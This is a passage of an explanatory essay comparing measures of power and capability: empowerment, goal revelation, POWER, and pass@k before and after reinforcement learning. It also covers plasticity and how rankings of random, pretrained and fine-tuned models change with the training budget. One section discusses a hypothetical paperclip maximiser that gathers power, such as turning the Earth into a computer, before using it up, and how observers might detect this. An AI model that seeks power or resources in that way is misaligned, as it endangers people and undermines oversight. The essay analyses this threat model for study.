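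If the robot makes the doors work instead, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. These 13 histories give 3.70 bits, and the person can attain all four goals. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave the person stuck outside the rooms. Its preference for the switches would grow without limit as the number of switches or steps increased.

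High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a device has two settings, and each produces the result the person wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires, each setting produces the other result 90% of the time. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well as before. But the person now never gets what they want, so the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

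These are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and always chose the best action for the goal. The average state had 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits.

Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, measures how similarly the three quantities rank the states of each world. The floor rises with individual power here, so the two rank states identically.

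| Pair of measures | Average rank correlation | Same state ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 58% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 42% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power order a randomly chosen pair of states the same way about 79% of the time. Agreement fell in worlds with more actions and outcomes. The simulations also made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires. Empowerment is therefore a fair guide to individual power when a person might want everything they can control, but not when much of it is like the board of switches.

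Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a second floor, which accounts for goals that would come about anyway. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a randomly picked goal would come about. If the first rate is 50% and the second is 12.5%, people reveal at least 0.60 bits about their goals. In the example of the sun and the tide, both rates are 100%, so the floor is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring both rates in deployed AI systems, since they can be estimated from records of use. But this floor is also above zero when people succeed less often than chance, so anyone using it must check which rate is higher.

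### The paperclip maximiser

The reader who asked Harris about babies also asked why anyone should average over goals at all, and gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, a machine that is good only at making paperclips. Most people would call it powerful, but its policy-limited POWER is no higher than if it acted at random.

Individual power gives a similar result. In the eight-trades example, a specialist certain to succeed in one trade and fail in the others would have a total of 1 with any exponent. The untrained newborn's total is 1.29 with an exponent of 2, and the specialist's total is higher than the newborn's only when the exponent is above about 2.3. The specialist's total is never higher than the elder's. The specialist's power is log₂ 1, or zero bits, the same as that of someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do.

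Harris replied that a paperclip maximiser would first gather POWER and then use it up. It might begin by turning the Earth into a computer, which would give it high POWER because the computer would be just as useful for making thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils. As the machine then turned everything into paperclips, other futures would become impossible and its POWER would fall. Harris expected it to end at zero, but under the normalised definition the lowest possible value is E[X]. An agent that could choose among nine rooms and then locked itself in one for good would go from 0.9 to 0.5. Harris suggested testing the idea by plotting an agent's POWER at each state on the way to its goal.

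The reply explains how a machine with one goal could reach a position of high POWER, where anyone watching for dangerous systems might notice it. But POWER assumes the best possible policy for each goal. The giant computer would be useful to an agent that knew how to make pencils with it. The reader's machine doesn't know how, so its policy-limited POWER could stay low throughout. The machine also has a reason to gather resources only if they let it make more paperclips than it would by starting at once. In the second phase, its POWER falls while it is changing the world the most.

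Part of the objection still stands, because an average over goals measures versatility, which isn't the only thing people mean by power. Someone worried about a paperclip-making machine needs to know its chance of attaining that one goal, especially if others try to stop it. Heitzig and Potham's C(s, g) gives this chance before any averaging, if the model includes the opposition.

A modeller could also weight goals by how likely a person is to have them, instead of equally. If all the weight is on paperclips, the machine gets the highest possible score. In the eight-trades example without training, putting all the weight on carpentry gives the adult carpenter a score of 1, the newborn 0.40, and an elder who knows only baking and tailoring 0.10.

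## Does a trained model score above an untrained one?

A language model with random weights is much like the newborn. With enough training it could learn to translate, program or do mathematics, but at first it outputs gibberish. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The model can then attempt almost any task, though often badly. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower range of tasks and makes it more reliable at them.

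We can compare the random, pretrained and fine-tuned models by how well they perform now, or by how well each would perform after a given amount of further training. The argument for the newborn depends on further training.

All three models get the same plain option count, since they choose from the same tokens and could in principle write the same texts. The random model scores higher on entropy. If it chooses about evenly among 50,000 tokens, each token carries 15.6 bits, and training reduces this. Measures that assume the best possible policy give all three models the same score if the weights count as the policy, while the random model scores no higher than chance on policy-limited POWER and effective empowerment.

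If the weights are part of the state, a measure can take further training into account. Anyone who has a trained network can replace its weights with random numbers with very little compute, whereas an adult can't become a newborn again. So if we assume the best possible trainer, a trained network scores at least as high as a random one of the same design at every training budget. If the random network scores higher, the trainer has kept weights it should have discarded.

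### Solving a problem in k tries

A language model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers call each answer a sample. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

A model's test score is the average over all the problems. The same formula gave the newborn in the eight-trades example a 40% chance of building a table in ten untrained attempts.

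Suppose a broad model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while a reliable model solves 70 of them 90% of the time and the rest never. These are the numbers of problems they can expect to solve:

| Samples per problem | Broad model | Reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 63 |
| 10 | 18 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 256 | 99 | 70 |

The broad model overtakes the reliable one at about 60 samples. Pass@k gives full credit if any of the k answers is correct, so it suits a user who can recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with a set of tests. For a user who can't check the answers, the relevant comparison is at k = 1.

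In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k of the n, picked at random, would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples from n. If two of 256 samples are correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%.

The random model would solve everything too if k, the number of samples, were astronomically large. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point about uniform sampling of tokens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, a particular ten-token solution would take about 10^47 tries on average. At any k that a computer could reach, the random model solves almost nothing that takes more than a lucky guess, so pass@k ranks it last.

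### The crossover after reinforcement learning

It is less settled whether fine-tuned models score higher than pretrained ones. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the models they started from overtook them as k increased, usually within tens or hundreds of samples.

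One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, through 450 training steps. These are its scores, in per cent, on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps raised the score by 14.9 points at k = 1 and lowered it by 0.8 at k = 256. The next 300 steps raised it by 3.2 at k = 1 and lowered it by 4.4 at k = 256, so most of the loss at k = 256 came after most of the gain at k = 1.

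On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once and a version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the model it started from had not solved, while the starting model solved 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the pretrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised scores at every k.

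### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore counted a sample only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model that checked each solution several times.

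One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the pretrained model caught up, as before. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the pretrained model could solve properly within a few tries. RLVR did not improve results on a set with many physics questions.

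Guessing probably explains part of the crossover in mathematics, but it can't explain all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test. They also read the pretrained 7B model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one sound solution.

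### Problems gained and lost

An overall fall in pass@256 can also hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 samples before RLVR. The model began solving some of them early in training, but as training continued, it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had been able to solve. Some of these apparent gains and losses may be luck, because a model that can solve a problem 0.1% of the time would still fail all 256 samples about 77% of the time.

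Part of their explanation is that most of the training can add little at large k. RLVR typically draws about eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still shifts the model toward the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rarely solved problems harder to solve.

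Chen and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that had no success in eight samples, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the pretrained model's. They then designed a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add. On AIME 2025, this method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems), while GRPO, a common RLVR method, lowered it to 46.7%. At k = 1, the new method scored 37.1% on a set of olympiad problems, below GRPO's 39.6% but above the pretrained model's 28.5%.

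A little outside help can also move the limit. GRPO credits an answer for scoring above its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every sample fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) located the problems near this limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models of seven or eight billion parameters, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the view in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that without outside exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the pretrained model already contains.

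### Does reliability have to cost breadth?

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the crossover is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In the proof, a model picks from a fixed set of strategies to solve problems, and training multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ grows with training. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a strategy can become more likely only if another becomes less likely.

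Suppose algebra always solves 80 of 100 problems and geometry always solves the other 20. Before training, the model tries algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40%. Training with τ = 3 changes this to about 90% and 10%.

| Samples per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 74 |
| 2 | 80 | 83 |
| 3 | 91 | 85 |

If each strategy is the only way to solve at least one problem, any change that raises the average makes at least one problem harder. If the hardest problems also depend only on strategies with below-average success, the untrained model must overtake the trained one at some k. Liu also shows that the curves can cross more than once. In Chen and colleagues' AIME 2025 results, one training method crossed the pretrained model's curve three times, but this could be noise because there were only 30 problems.

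The most important assumption in Liu's theorem is that the model picks its strategy without regard to the problem. A model that learned to recognise geometry problems could solve all 100 on the first try. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes something like this in a small arithmetic world. A model that had seen both forward and backward solutions began by choosing between them at random. Reinforcement learning then improved its backward reasoning on the problems suited to it and left it unchanged on the others. Models that had seen only one kind of solution levelled off at about 60% or 50% on harder problems, because they had no better strategy to select. Liu's theorem therefore describes a real pressure on models that share strategies across problems, but it doesn't prove that reliability must always reduce breadth.

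### When sharpening amounts to a new ability

The dispute also depends on what counts as new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after reinforcement learning, although it had solved each at least once within 64 samples before training. Short training had therefore mostly made existing solutions more likely. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

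But a small improvement in each step can make a long problem solvable in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the difficulty of long problems a "multiplicative barrier", because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 tries, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95% without teaching the model any new kind of step, it solves the problem 36% of the time.

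If capability means attaining goals, this is a real gain, as the carpenter's training was. The experiments support the narrower claim that with plain RLVR, a model often loses the ability to solve some problems it could previously solve only rarely. They tested open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they don't show how much the largest models would gain from far longer reinforcement learning.

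### What a model can learn next

A rare success also matters because a model can learn from it. If the broad and reliable models from the earlier example continue training with GRPO at eight samples per problem, the broad model finds a correct answer to about 15 of the 100 problems on the first pass. After 20 passes it would have found one for about 96, even without improving. The reliable model never finds one for the 30 problems it can't solve. At large k, pass@k therefore indicates how much a model could learn by trial and error, and a pretrained model may be able to learn more this way than one that has had much more reinforcement learning.

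A random model almost never produces a correct solution to a hard problem, so training has nothing to reinforce. Yue and colleagues give this as a reason why reinforcement learning on language starts from a pretrained model, while programs for Go and video games could start from scratch. The number of possible texts is so much larger that a model with no prior knowledge would hardly ever earn a reward.

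When a trainer can supply worked examples, the random model can learn, but it needs far more of them. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned language models on Python code. A model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python, did as well as a model that started untrained and saw roughly a thousand times as much Python. The advantage shrank as the amount of Python grew, and small models with plenty of Python could do slightly worse after pretraining than without it, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification.

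Results in computer vision are similar. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained networks to find objects in photographs. Networks that started untrained matched pretrained ones if they trained for longer on 118,000 images, or even on a tenth of them, but fell far behind with only 1,000.

### What training costs in later learning

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so a fresh network would have done better on them.

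Dohare and colleagues prevented this loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units. Lyle and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), found that combining two common techniques was also highly effective. One keeps the signals inside each layer on a steady scale, and the other keeps the weights small.

A shorter training history can also reduce a network's later accuracy. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It was about four percentage points less accurate on new images than a fresh network trained on the full set from the start, so discarding the weights after the first stage would have worked better.

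More pretraining can also hurt large language models. Springer and colleagues, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The longer-trained version was better before fine-tuning. After a small amount of fine-tuning to follow instructions, it was more than 2% worse on several standard tests. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that fine-tuning disrupts more of what the model has learned. Both versions were still far more capable than a random network would have been with the same fine-tuning.

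### Plasticity as the influence of observations

Plasticity also has a formal definition that concerns information instead of learning. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it as the amount of information that flows from what an agent observes to what it does. For a series of observations O and actions A, they use a quantity called directed information:

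I(O → A) = the sum over steps i of I(O₁ … Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the observations so far give about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions give. An agent's plasticity is the largest value this sum takes in any environment from a chosen set. Abel and colleagues also extend the definition to observations and actions from different periods, so one can ask how childhood observations affect adult behaviour.

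Empowerment measures the flow in the other direction, from actions to observations. The definitions treat agent and environment alike, since each receives and sends signals. An agent's plasticity in a given environment therefore equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment over her.

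A theorem then limits how much of both an agent can have over the same periods:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m depends on the length of the periods and on how many different observations and actions there are. If each signal is a single bit, the total can't exceed about one bit per step. The reason is that the information the two series share divides into a part that flows from agent to environment and a part that flows back. An agent that only copies what it sees adds nothing of its own, and an agent that fully determines what it sees learns nothing new from looking.

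Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random and the switch does nothing, so the mouse can be highly plastic but has no empowerment. In the room at the other end, the switch controls the light completely, so the mouse can be highly empowered but has no plasticity. In the rooms between, more of one means less of the other.

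The theorem limits plasticity and empowerment only when both are measured over the same periods, so an agent may have high plasticity at one time and high empowerment at another. It therefore doesn't prove that a skilled agent must be slow to learn. The definition of plasticity also doesn't require any lasting change. A thermostat that responds to unpredictable temperatures has a full bit of plasticity per step if it switches the heating on for half of the readings, yet it never learns anything. A student who learns French from a fixed textbook has no plasticity, because the text could not have been different. Abel and colleagues accept that plasticity is zero in every environment without chance, and suggest variants that measure how much observations influence an agent's memory or parameters instead of its actions.

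The difference matters if someone tries to maximise plasticity. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, computed policies that do this in small worlds. In a world with two states, the policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In another, the agent chose a room where every move took it to a random place over one where it could move freely. The random room had more unpredictable events to react to but nothing to learn. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, therefore proposes reporting this kind of plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent updates itself.

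By this definition, a fine-tuned chatbot with frozen weights has high plasticity because its answers depend closely on the questions. An untrained network that gives every token nearly the same probability has very little, although a trainer could still turn it into many different models. The trained model therefore scores higher, but the score measures how much it responds to its input rather than how well it learns.

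### Plasticity as lasting gains from experience

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measure whether experience makes an agent better at later tasks. They define plasticity as

(later score − initial score) / cost of learning

and take the scores from games that the agent did not learn from. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. After each round of play, the agent reviews its games and writes programs, strategies and notes, and a fresh copy of the same model inherits these for the next round.

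They ran 20 such rounds in chess, Go and Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides. In the harder version of chess, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3% of the available points. It wrote its own chess engine and repaired it after mistakes. For example, after leaving its king under attack, it added a search for ways out of check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%.

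Fable 5 reached the highest level over the three games, but Sol gained more for the money. Before each model's improvement nearly levelled off, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost and Fable 5 gained 57. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable gain. In chess, it ignored its saved tools and notes in about 98% of the decisions where they were relevant. The ranking depends on the task. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to about 420 over 40 rounds.

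Prices affect these figures, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of experience from that of the extra computing used to review it. The study also compares only finished models, not stages of training. But a random network would score zero, because it couldn't play a sensible game or write a usable note. For an agent that learns this way, the ability to benefit from experience comes from training.

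### How the order changes with the training budget

Which model ranks first depends on how much further training the comparison allows and on what the training consists of. For a new task, the evidence suggests roughly these orders:

| Further training | Likely order |
|---|---|
| None | a model fine-tuned on similar tasks, then the pretrained model, then the random one |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | pretrained and fine-tuned models well ahead; the random one gets no useful signal |
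| A small set of worked examples | the pretrained model far ahead of the random one |
| Enough examples for a fresh network to master the task | the pretrained and random models about level |
| Plentiful examples, or thousands of earlier tasks with ordinary training | the random network sometimes ahead |

The training budget the random network needs to match the pretrained one depends on the task. In the object-finding experiments, somewhere between 1,000 and about 12,000 images was enough. For general language ability, the random network would have to repeat something like the original pretraining, which for Qwen2.5 used about 18 trillion tokens. The pretrained model could use the same budget to learn something else.

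Pass@1 ranks models correctly for someone who needs an answer now, provided the test problems resemble their own. Pass@256 is a better guide for someone who can check many answers or plans more reinforcement learning, and it may rank the pretrained model above the fine-tuned one. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the order reversed as early as four to eight samples on a standard set of mathematics problems, where the GRPO-trained model led by 0.8 points at k = 4 and trailed by 1.6 at k = 8. Neither score is enough to compare how well models learn from examples. For that, a researcher has to train each model on the same new task and measure the result at several budgets.
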